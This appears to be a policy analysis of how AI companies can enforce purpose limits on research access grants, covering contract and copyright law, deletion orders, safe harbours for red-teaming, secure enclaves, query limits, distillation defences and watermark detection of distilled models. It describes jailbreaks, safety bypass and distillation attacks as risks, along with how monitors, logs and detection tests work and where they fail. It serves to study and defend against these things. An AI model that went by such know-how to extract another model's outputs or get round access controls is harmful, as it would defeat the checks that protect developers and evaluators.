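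A grantor that wins may still recover little, because contract damages normally cover what the grantor lost rather than what the grantee gained. If a team uses free credit to build a product that doesn't compete with the grantor's, the loss may be little more than the price of the credit. The grantor might also have a claim against a spin-off that knowingly encouraged the breach, but not against one that received a fine-tuned model without knowing of the breach.

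### The "mirage" argument

Copyright would solve much of this problem because it binds everyone, not only the people who signed an agreement. A copyright licence is permission to copy, so if the owner makes a purpose limit a condition of that permission, anyone who copies outside the limit infringes. American courts distinguish such conditions from covenants, which are ordinary promises in a licence that the owner can enforce only through contract law.

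But the grantor must own a copyright in the first place. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that AI companies mostly don't:

1. *Outputs have no human author.* The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely machine-made work, and many AI companies disclaim their outputs or assign them to the user.
2. *Weights probably have none either.* People choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets each number. Weights are also functional, and US copyright does not protect processes or methods of operation.
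3. *The training data mostly belongs to others.* Companies collect much of it from the internet, and taking nearly everything available is not a creative selection.
4. *The code that runs the model is replaceable.* Copyright probably protects it, but users can run the weights with other software.
5. *Many restrictions therefore depend on contract alone, and copyright law may override the contract too.* Lawyers call this preemption. It stops someone from using state law to create a private version of copyright over material that Congress left free.

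Courts disagree about when copyright law blocks a contract claim. Many ask whether the contract claim has an "extra element" that a copyright claim lacks. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that the agreement itself met this test and enforced a ban on commercial use of a database. Another appeals court was stricter in 2022, when it rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court found that Genius was in effect trying to control copying, which is what a copyright claim does. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California asked instead whether the terms frustrated the aims of copyright law, and decided that X's ban on collecting public posts did.

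Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training competing models are the terms most vulnerable to legal challenge, while non-commercial limits are more likely to be enforceable. As of 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms of use. This doesn't much concern them, because they think many such terms discourage honest research and competition, and that legislation should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

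### Objections and later rulings

One objection is that weights are like the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which copyright protects although nobody can read them. Henderson and Lemley answer that those digits are a translation of code a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. Their answer is persuasive, but no court appears to have tested it. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, agrees that weights are neither expressive works nor separate inventions.

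A better objection is that preemption might not reach material too far outside copyright, so the contract would remain in force. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley acknowledged that no case had directly decided whether preemption covers machine-made text. They expect that it does, since it already covers facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

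For research grants, the most important limit on the argument is that the judge in X's case said he was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A grant that a company and a university negotiate and sign therefore looks much safer than terms that a researcher accepts by clicking. His approach is also unusual. The law professor Guy Rub praised it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, but called it one of very few such cases.

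On 30 March 2026, a judge in the same California district ruled the other way. Reddit had sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which belong in federal court. The judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026). She found that Reddit's ban on collecting data for commercial use went beyond the rights in copyright law. The ruling helps anyone who wants to enforce a purpose limit, though Reddit still has to prove its case. It may also help Anthropic, because winning would have made its own terms harder to enforce.

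Copyright can still protect material that people wrote. On 29 September 2026, an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win over ROSS Intelligence, a former legal-research rival (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court held 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' case summaries original enough for copyright and ruled that training a competing system on them was not fair use. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. By the same reasoning, safety-test questions written by experts probably have more protection than the model they test. If a grantee passed the questions to a start-up that trained on them, the owner could try suing the start-up directly.

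### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is well suited to protecting unreleased weights, internal reports and unpublished training methods. The owner must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained the information improperly or used it in breach of a duty, such as one created by a confidentiality agreement. A competitor that hires a researcher and knowingly uses a confidential method the researcher brings can be liable even if the competitor never signed the access grant.

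Trade secret law does not cover everything a grantee learns. A method the researcher invented is not the grantor's secret unless the agreement makes it one, and anything the grantor publishes stops being secret. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. It is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, since it involves no theft of weights, as Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out.

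In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic accused them of breaking its terms but not of anything "definitively illegal", in the words of Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work*. If a company with that much evidence has an uncertain case, a grantor that suspects one researcher of reusing a few thousand outputs has a much weaker case.

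### Research funders

A public funder can stop paying for a project, recover money or, in serious cases, exclude an institution from US federal awards, usually for up to three years. A university that depends on such money would fear losing it far more than a lawsuit over free API credit. But the funder can enforce only its own terms. The US government defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so honest work for the wrong purpose doesn't count. To enforce a purpose limit, a funder has to make compliance with the access agreement a condition of the award. These penalties wouldn't affect a start-up that has no public funding.

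### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than any private grantor in acting against products derived from data. Its 2019 order in the Cambridge Analytica case required the deletion of algorithms developed even partly from data taken from Facebook users.

The clearer case is the FTC's January 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Everalbum used photos that people had uploaded for storage to develop facial recognition, and it kept photos from people who had closed their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC went further than the photos because a model keeps what it learned from data after the data is gone. The settlement therefore gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "Affected Work Product", meaning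 any model or algorithm developed even partly with the improperly obtained data (Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024)). A proposed 2023 settlement with an education technology company had a similar clause, according to CyberScoop.

An order like this takes away the product itself, which can hurt more than a fine. But it has several limits:

- *Its legal basis is uncertain.* Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, relied on a general power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation, as Mintz reports. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get remedies in a settlement that a court might not grant.
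- *The FTC may be losing interest.* Its 2026 settlement with OkCupid and Match required neither deletion nor payment, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.
- *It exists to protect consumers.* An AI company whose research partner breaks a private agreement can't expect the FTC to enforce it, and the FTC has little power over universities.
- *It binds the company in the settlement.* A customer that already holds a copy of the model may not have to delete it.

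European data protection authorities have a firmer legal basis when personal data is involved, because the GDPR itself contains a purpose limit. They can order erasure and impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. When no personal data is involved, the company granting access would have to put a deletion duty in the contract, as Google DeepMind does for AlphaGenome.

### When a penalty deters

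Suppose a grantee weighs the profit from drifting against the risk of getting caught. A penalty deters if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L the loss if that happens and G the gain from drifting. In an invented example, a start-up could make $2 million by turning a research derivative into a product. It has a 5% chance of getting caught and would then lose $1 million. The expected penalty is

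0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

or one-fortieth of the gain. The grantor could change any of the three numbers:

- *The loss.* At a 5% chance of detection, it would have to exceed $40 million. The grantor can't simply write that into the contract, because American courts won't enforce an agreed sum far above any plausible loss. The start-up may not have $40 million anyway.
- *The chance.* With a loss of $1 million, even certain detection would not be enough. Both numbers have to rise. A 30% chance of losing $8 million would do it, with an expected penalty of $2.4 million.
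- *The gain.* If the start-up could take away so little that drifting earned it less than $50,000, the original penalty would be enough.

A remedy that also takes away the profit helps less than one might expect. The condition for deterrence becomes p × (G + L) > G. With an additional loss of $1 million, the chance of detection would still have to exceed two-thirds. With no additional loss, the remedy would deter only if detection were certain, because a start-up that gets caught is no worse off than before.

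The 5% also combines several steps, because the grantor must notice the drift, prove it and decide to pursue it. If the chances of these are 20%, 50% and 50%, the combined chance is 5%. Proving a purpose is difficult, so a rule about outputs that an auditor can check might raise the second figure to 90% and the combined chance to 9%. The expected penalty would then be $90,000, still far below $2 million.

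Losing future access can work better, though mainly against universities. Suppose that access is worth $400,000 a year to a laboratory that expects to need it for ten years and values each year 10% less than the one before. A permanent ban would cost it

$400,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ $2.6 million

A laboratory with a 5% risk of losing $2.6 million has an expected loss of $130,000. If it could earn only $100,000 by licensing the derivative, it would do better to comply. A start-up that needs one more year of access risks losing $400,000. At the same 5% risk, its expected loss is $20,000, compared with a gain of $2 million. Its owners may also sell it or switch to another model before anyone notices the breach.

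But the laboratory and its members have different interests. A doctoral student about to join a company could take the benefit and leave the laboratory with the ban. The calculation also assumes that people drift deliberately. A team that drifts in small steps may never weigh the penalty against the benefit, and a reminder to check its work against the application might do more good than a larger penalty.

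### Purpose terms as a weapon against critics

The threat of losing access can also deter criticism. A company is almost certain to see a published paper about its model's faults, whereas it may never catch a researcher who secretly reuses a method. If the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will call the paper a breach and ban the laboratory, publishing has an expected cost of $260,000, twice that of secretly reusing a method. Vague terms make this worse, because almost any embarrassing experiment might fall outside "safety research".

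Alexi makes a similar complaint about Fastcase. LawNext reports that Alexi calls the breach claim a pretext for removing a competitor after the legal software company Clio bought Fastcase's parent. Fastcase denies this and argues that its motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract. If courts accept that argument, a critic who has committed a minor breach gets little protection from showing that the company really objected to the criticism.

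The problem goes beyond research grants. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) argues that AI providers can use their terms to opt out of existing law, and that very few users read those terms.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) collected evidence about how companies' terms affect safety research. They reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that leading companies' terms forbade much of what testers do, such as getting past a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Only three of the seven companies were found to have an appeals process. Their most detailed case is that of an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended for showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work.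 Midjourney's terms at one point warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You".

The review of policies is solid, but the evidence on suspensions is weaker. Longpre and colleagues withhold most details to protect the researchers, and the artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's co-authors. They also drew on informal discussions with colleagues, which they admit leave out anyone the terms had deterred from starting. The evidence shows that companies could punish critics and that researchers had few ways to object, but not how often companies do so.

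### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments called safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and waives any terms that would forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, to have an independent party review applications, and to offer appeals and reinstatement. It may not limit research just because the results could hurt its interests.

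The researchers must test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and delete any private data they come across. They may have to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company should decide whether the researchers acted in good faith. Trusted bodies such as universities could approve them beforehand, or an independent panel could review suspensions afterwards.

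More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. The companies' responses were partial, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*:

| Company | Position by February 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft |
| Anthropic | Began paying for reports of broad jailbreaks in high-risk areas |
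| Cohere | Allowed stress tests and attacks on its API, without an explicit legal promise |
| Meta | Protected security research, but kept "final and sole discretion" over good faith |

None of the major developers offered comprehensive protection. The EU's Code of Practice has since given outside evaluators who meet its conditions some protection against retaliation.

### Protecting research without protecting drift

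The proposal covers models already public. People could take more from a research-only tier, so a broad promise not to punish "good-faith research" could shield purpose drift from penalties. The definition that Longpre and colleagues borrow from the US Department of Justice offers some protection, because it requires researchers to use their findings "primarily" to promote security or safety. But "primarily" still allows a profitable sideline, and a reviewer would again have to judge the researcher's purpose.

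A safe harbour for privileged access could instead protect specific acts. It would cover testing the model, reporting flaws to the company and publishing the results after an agreed delay, but not training another model on the outputs, handing over a fine-tuned model or selling a product built on the outputs or a fine-tuned model. If a researcher published a paper on a new jailbreak and also broke the terms of the grant by selling a filter trained on the model's transcripts, the company could act over the filter but could not block the paper or ban the researcher for publishing it.

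The company might still use the filter as an excuse, but two further rules would make that harder. First, the penalty should match the breach. A laboratory that made a forbidden derivative would usually have to delete it and hand over the profits, and would be banned only in serious or repeated cases. This weakens deterrence somewhat, because laboratories fear a ban most, but it is probably worth accepting to protect honest criticism. Second, the company should have to show an independent reviewer how it treated other grantees who did the same thing. It could suspend access immediately in an emergency, provided that it gave written reasons within a few days and the reviewer ruled within a few weeks.

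## Technical limits on what researchers can do and take away

A penalty works only after someone notices a breach. A grantor can also make breaches harder to commit by keeping the model on its own computers and having researchers use it there. In a secure research environment, people work on a controlled computer system and take away only results that someone has checked.

### One session, from login to expiry

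Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a model can tell a test from real use. The researcher plans to record the model's activations while it reads 10,000 prompts, half of them tests, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.

1. *Identity check.* The researcher signs in with a hardware key to an account that belongs to one named person.
2. *Approved project.* The system loads the project's permissions: one version of the model, activations from 40 layers, no fine-tuning, access until 30 June.
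3. *Restricted tools.* The workspace has approved software, no internet connection and no way to copy text out.
4. *Logged queries.* The system records every prompt and operation, and stops at the project's limit of 20,000 prompts.
5. *Output review.* The researcher asks to export a chart, a table of 40 accuracy figures and the classifier. A reviewer opens each file, releases the chart and the table, and holds back the classifier.
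6. *Expiry.* On 30 June the account closes automatically. The grantor erases the workspace, or archives it in case someone needs to reproduce the result.

The classifier is the difficult file. If each prompt has 500 tokens and each layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations take up

10,000 × 500 × 40 × 8,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 terabytes

while a classifier with one weight for each of those 8,000 numbers at each layer takes up only 640 kilobytes. A limit on file size, like the one UK Biobank first promised, would stop the activations and let the classifier through, although a company could build the classifier into a commercial monitoring tool. Someone has to open the file and know what it is.

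The environment doesn't prevent every change of aim. The researcher could start using the same activations to work out how to make the model faster, and the log would show the same kinds of operation as before. But the researcher could take the results out only by getting them past the reviewer or by remembering them.

### Enclaves that keep both sides' secrets

An ordinary environment of this kind lets the company see the researcher's work. That may be acceptable for a study of activations, but an evaluator with a secret benchmark has to worry that the company will train on the questions. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

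The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, it computes and signs a hash of its software. The hash is a short code that changes if the software does. Each party checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and sends its material only if they match. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that some trust is still necessary, but the cloud company and the chip's maker would have to collude to cheat.

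Both parties must also approve the program that will run. If one of them wants to hide part of its code, the software can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with two AI companies. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, and with Singapore's AI safety institute.

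| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons and from the Singapore institute |
| What the enclave protected | Only stand-ins for the real material | The weights from the evaluators, and the prompts and answers from Google |
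| Main cost | 28 minutes on a joint call, of which 71 seconds went on moving files and computing | Legal agreements and code review |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed its main goal because neither side had anything confidential at stake. The 2026 pilots met that goal, with some gaps. Google could not rewrite all of its code to use only open-source functions, so AVERI had to accept parts that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though less than if it had sent its prompts through an ordinary API.

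The extra computing is a minor obstacle. Both papers cite a figure of under 5% from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Model size is a bigger obstacle. Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion two-byte weights would need at least 25 such chips just to hold it. Enclaves that span many chips are the next step in the *Double Blind Evals* plan.

Joint approval of code could do a lot to prevent purpose drift, because a program that sends the model 500 questions and returns one score does the same thing even if the evaluator's aims change. But the protection depends on what the program releases. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so AVERI had the full text, which Google could not read.

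Approval also suits fixed tests better than exploratory research. If every approval took as long as it did in 2024, a team that tried 20 small experiments in a day would spend more than nine hours on approvals. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties had to be online at the same time.

Interpretability researchers need something more flexible. NNsight, an open-source tool, lets a researcher write an experiment on a model's internals and send it to a remote server. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, runs such experiments on open-weight models, so it saves researchers the cost of hardware but has no secret weights to protect. The 2024 pilot let the researcher see the model's whole architecture, and its organisers named NNsight as a possible way to hide the architecture in future. A company that keeps its weights secret could offer a similar service, but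 it would have to check the numbers it sent back, since some could help a user reconstruct the weights.

### The RUSI taskforce's framework

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a broader plan for securing outside access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The plan covers closed models and private evaluators, but not open models or government regulators. It draws on three online workshops and individual consultations with a total of 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts, and Google supported the work.

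The framework has seven categories of risk:

- *Model theft*: someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model or its safeguards.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
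- *Accidental exposure*: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- *Credential compromise*: an outsider gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- *Access persistence*: access continues after the agreed period.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their access–risk matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. Four of the eight kinds of access look like this:

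| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |

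The ratings come from research, public incidents and the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The matrix is useful because it separates kinds of access that the usual levels, from black-box to white-box, group together. For example, a company can use it to see the risks of letting someone read activations but not change them.

The recommended controls are of three kinds:

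| Kind | Examples | Effect on an honest grantee whose aims change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Enclaves, environments that block exports, API functions limited to the task, watermarked outputs, logins that expire | Limits what the grantee can do and take, whatever the aim |
| Procedural | Vetting, security training, session logs, review of query patterns, checklists for ending access | May reveal a change if a reviewer compares the work with the project |
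| Contractual | Data destruction, bans on saving outputs for distillation, non-compete clauses, notice of incidents | Gives a remedy afterwards, if the terms cover the new use |

The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although the matrix rates it a high risk for anyone who can change a model's internals. Some controls listed under other risks would help, such as fine-tuning in an isolated system.

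Hurel and colleagues concentrate on deliberate attacks and accidents, and purpose drift by an honest grantee is neither. Suppose an evaluator gets three months' access to test a model's hacking skills, and in the second month starts using the same functions to improve a security product. The login is genuine, nothing has leaked, and every operation may be on the approved list. Limiting the available functions would help only if the product work needed functions that the evaluation did not. A review of query patterns might reveal customers' code among the test exercises, and the ban on saving outputs for distillation would protect the model from one kind of copying. The evaluator would still keep the improved product after the access expired.

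The framework includes no step for checking whether the purpose of access has changed. It recommends regular checks on access, but these are meant to find logins that should have ended. It mentions "purpose limitation" once, next to data minimisation, and explains that evaluators should request only the access they need. A company could fill the gap by adding drift as an eighth category with two controls: a short restatement of purpose every month, and fresh approval when the grantee's owner or funding changes.

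Google's support is a reason to check what the framework's categories omit. None of them covers a company that trains on its testers' questions or uses their findings for other purposes. But alongside its demands on evaluators, the framework holds developers responsible for most of the technical controls and recommends safe-harbour terms for good-faith research.

### Query limits and blocking distillation

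Controls inside the environment don't affect outputs that have already left it, so AI companies have also tried to stop people from collecting enough outputs to train another model. These efforts have mostly been aimed at large-scale collection by outsiders. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

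The defences have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI has focused on protecting its models' hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how OpenAI broke up a campaign, begun in early July, to extract that reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

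These figures are of little use for judging research grantees, who have real accounts and permission to send many prompts. Some grantees may also see a model's reasoning, which companies should show to outside evaluators under the EU Code. A grantee also needs far less data than a rival company. If Anthropic's new methods had shrunk the campaigns it exposed in February by 90 to 99%, between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges would have remained, more than the 52,000 examples used to train Stanford's Alpaca.

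A grantor can set a much tighter query limit for a grantee because it knows what the project requires. A test of 100 tasks with 50 attempts each takes 5,000 queries, so a limit of 10,000 leaves room for mistakes and would rule out a copy on Alpaca's scale. It would not prevent the grantee from copying a narrow skill. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to at most 5,000 mathematics problems, and the small model's scores on a school mathematics test rose by 10 to 15%.

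### Detecting a model trained on saved outputs

If a grantee trains a model on saved outputs, the grantor may be able to detect it afterwards. One method is watermarking, in which the company's software uses a secret key to influence which of several plausible tokens the model picks. Readers can't see the difference, but a model trained on the text inherits a faint trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

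Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, look for the trace without seeing the suspect model's weights:

1. They put questions to the suspect model and collect its answers.
2. They use a small unrelated model to calculate which changes to its own weights would make those answers more likely. This gives the answers a direction.
3. They do the same for text from the original model under the real key and under M decoy keys that the company never used.
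4. They remove the directions that ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common, and check which key's direction is closest to the suspect's.

If b decoys match at least as well as the real key, the chance of so good a match by luck is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

If none of 999 decoys is a better match, the p-value is 0.001. At that threshold, the method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled models when the watermark depended on one token of context and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The trace was still detectable after compression of the model and after further training by reinforcement learning. The suspect models were small, with at most 8.2 billion weights, and were mostly trained on mathematics. A negative result applies only to the subject that the auditor tested.

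A match would show that someone had trained on the company's text, but not which grantee had supplied it. The company could give each research project its own key, but testing more keys makes a false match more likely. To keep the chance of any false match for one suspect at 0.1% across 200 projects, the company would have to test each key at a 0.0005% false-match rate, which takes 199,999 decoy keys. Generating text under all the keys is the main cost, so this would probably be practical only for a short list of suspects.

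Other methods need no watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. If one candidate teacher's text is much more predictable to the later version than to the earlier one, the later version probably learned from that teacher. When the researchers knew that the true teacher was among four candidates, the method identified it correctly for all 19 models they had trained. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough.

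Deciding whether a model had learned from any of the candidates was harder. Accuracy was 82.9% on new student models but fell to 60.5% when the teacher was new to the test, where guessing would give 50%. With new teachers, the test also picked a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases where the right one was not among the candidates, which is far too often to support an accusation. Identification failed completely when the researchers compared only a reasoning model's final answers. A company can use its own model's hidden reasoning for this test, but an independent auditor would have to ask the company for it.

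In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) tested one teacher model and detected every model distilled from it at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, an auditor who tested 200 models that weren't distilled from the teacher would wrongly flag about four.

These tests can justify a closer look, such as a request for the suspect's training records, and a watermark match at 0.001 would be fairly strong evidence. But the grantor first has to suspect a particular model and be able to query it. It couldn't test a distilled model that a company used only internally.

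### Fingerprints and deletion

A fingerprint identifies a copy of a model. It can be a pattern in the weights, like the identifier that Google DeepMind puts in each copy of AlphaFold 3, or an unusual answer that the model gives only to a secret question. It would help trace a leak, or show that a spin-off's product contains a university's fine-tuned copy. It wouldn't show that the copy was being used for an unauthorized purpose, since the university may have had permission to pass it on. Fingerprints are useful mainly when grantees hold the weights, which companies with closed models rarely allow. They also aren't permanent. Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed similar marks that models had inherited from watermarked text.

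Deletion is reliable only where the grantor controls the storage. An enclave creates a new memory key each time it starts and destroys the key when it stops, so anything left in its memory becomes unreadable. A developer that hosts a fine-tuned model can delete it on the agreed date. But once a grantee has downloaded a file, no test can prove that every copy is gone. Hurel and colleagues therefore list data destruction among the contractual controls.

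### Controls for each carrier of drift

| Control | Grantee's use | Derivative | Grantee organisation | Grantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools and query limits | Block functions outside the project | Leave less to build with | Little effect | None |
| Output review | Little effect on work inside the environment | Stops files that a reviewer recognises | A new owner gets only released files | None |
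| Distillation detection | None | Can expose a model trained on outputs, if the grantor can query it | Works after a takeover too | None |
| Fingerprints | None | Link a copied model to its source | Work after a takeover too | None |
| Deletion | Ends work on the deleted material | Reliable on the grantor's servers, a promise elsewhere | Most useful before a sale | Could cover testers' data, but only as a promise |
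| Expiry and fresh approval | Force a regular check of purpose | No effect on copies already outside | Strong, if a change of owner triggers a review | None |
| Enclave with jointly approved code | Limits each run to the agreed program | Depends on what the program releases | Little effect | Keeps tests out of the company's training data |

The last column is nearly empty because grantors design most of these controls to protect themselves. The enclave is the exception. If Epoch AI had been able to run FrontierMath in one, nobody would have had to rely on OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems.

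### What leaves anyway

None of these controls covers what a researcher remembers, such as which layer gave the best classifier. The grantor could hide such details, but that would make the research impossible.

Publication releases a method to everyone, including companies that could never have joined the programme. Delaying publication gives the grantor time to fix a dangerous flaw, but doesn't keep a useful method out of products for long.

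Output review also takes time. If 60 projects each exported four files a week and each file took half an hour to review, reviewers would spend 120 hours a week, the work of more than three full-time staff. Researchers can view their results inside the environment while they wait, so a two-day delay may not matter much to a year-long project. But in an evaluation lasting 20 business days, a team that had to wait for each of five exports before planning its next step would lose half its time.

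### Who reads the logs

A company that logs every query can see which faults researchers are looking for, fix only those, and prepare its reply before they finish. It might also train its models on their questions. Researchers who know this may avoid the experiments most likely to embarrass the company, though these are often the ones worth doing.

The Gemini pilots show that a company can do without seeing an evaluator's prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This protects auditors from the company, but it also removes one of the company's ways of catching drift, since Google can't notice when an evaluator starts using the prompts for something else.

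A third party could hold the logs instead, perhaps the same independent trustee that approves projects. The company would see only totals, such as the number of queries and the functions used. The log-holder could read the contents in random checks, or if the totals looked odd or someone complained, and would tell the company only whether the work still matched the project. This would protect auditors fairly well, although the company could still infer some things from the totals, such as where an auditor is looking if there is a sudden run of 50,000 queries to a model's safety filter.

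The main weakness of this arrangement is its slow response. If someone uses an evaluator's account to get help with a real attack, the company can't wait a week for a committee to decide what to do. An automated monitor inside the environment could pause the session and alert the log-holder, who would have to decide within hours whether to restore access or tell the company more. This requires paying technical staff to cover nights and weekends, so it makes sense only for the riskiest access.
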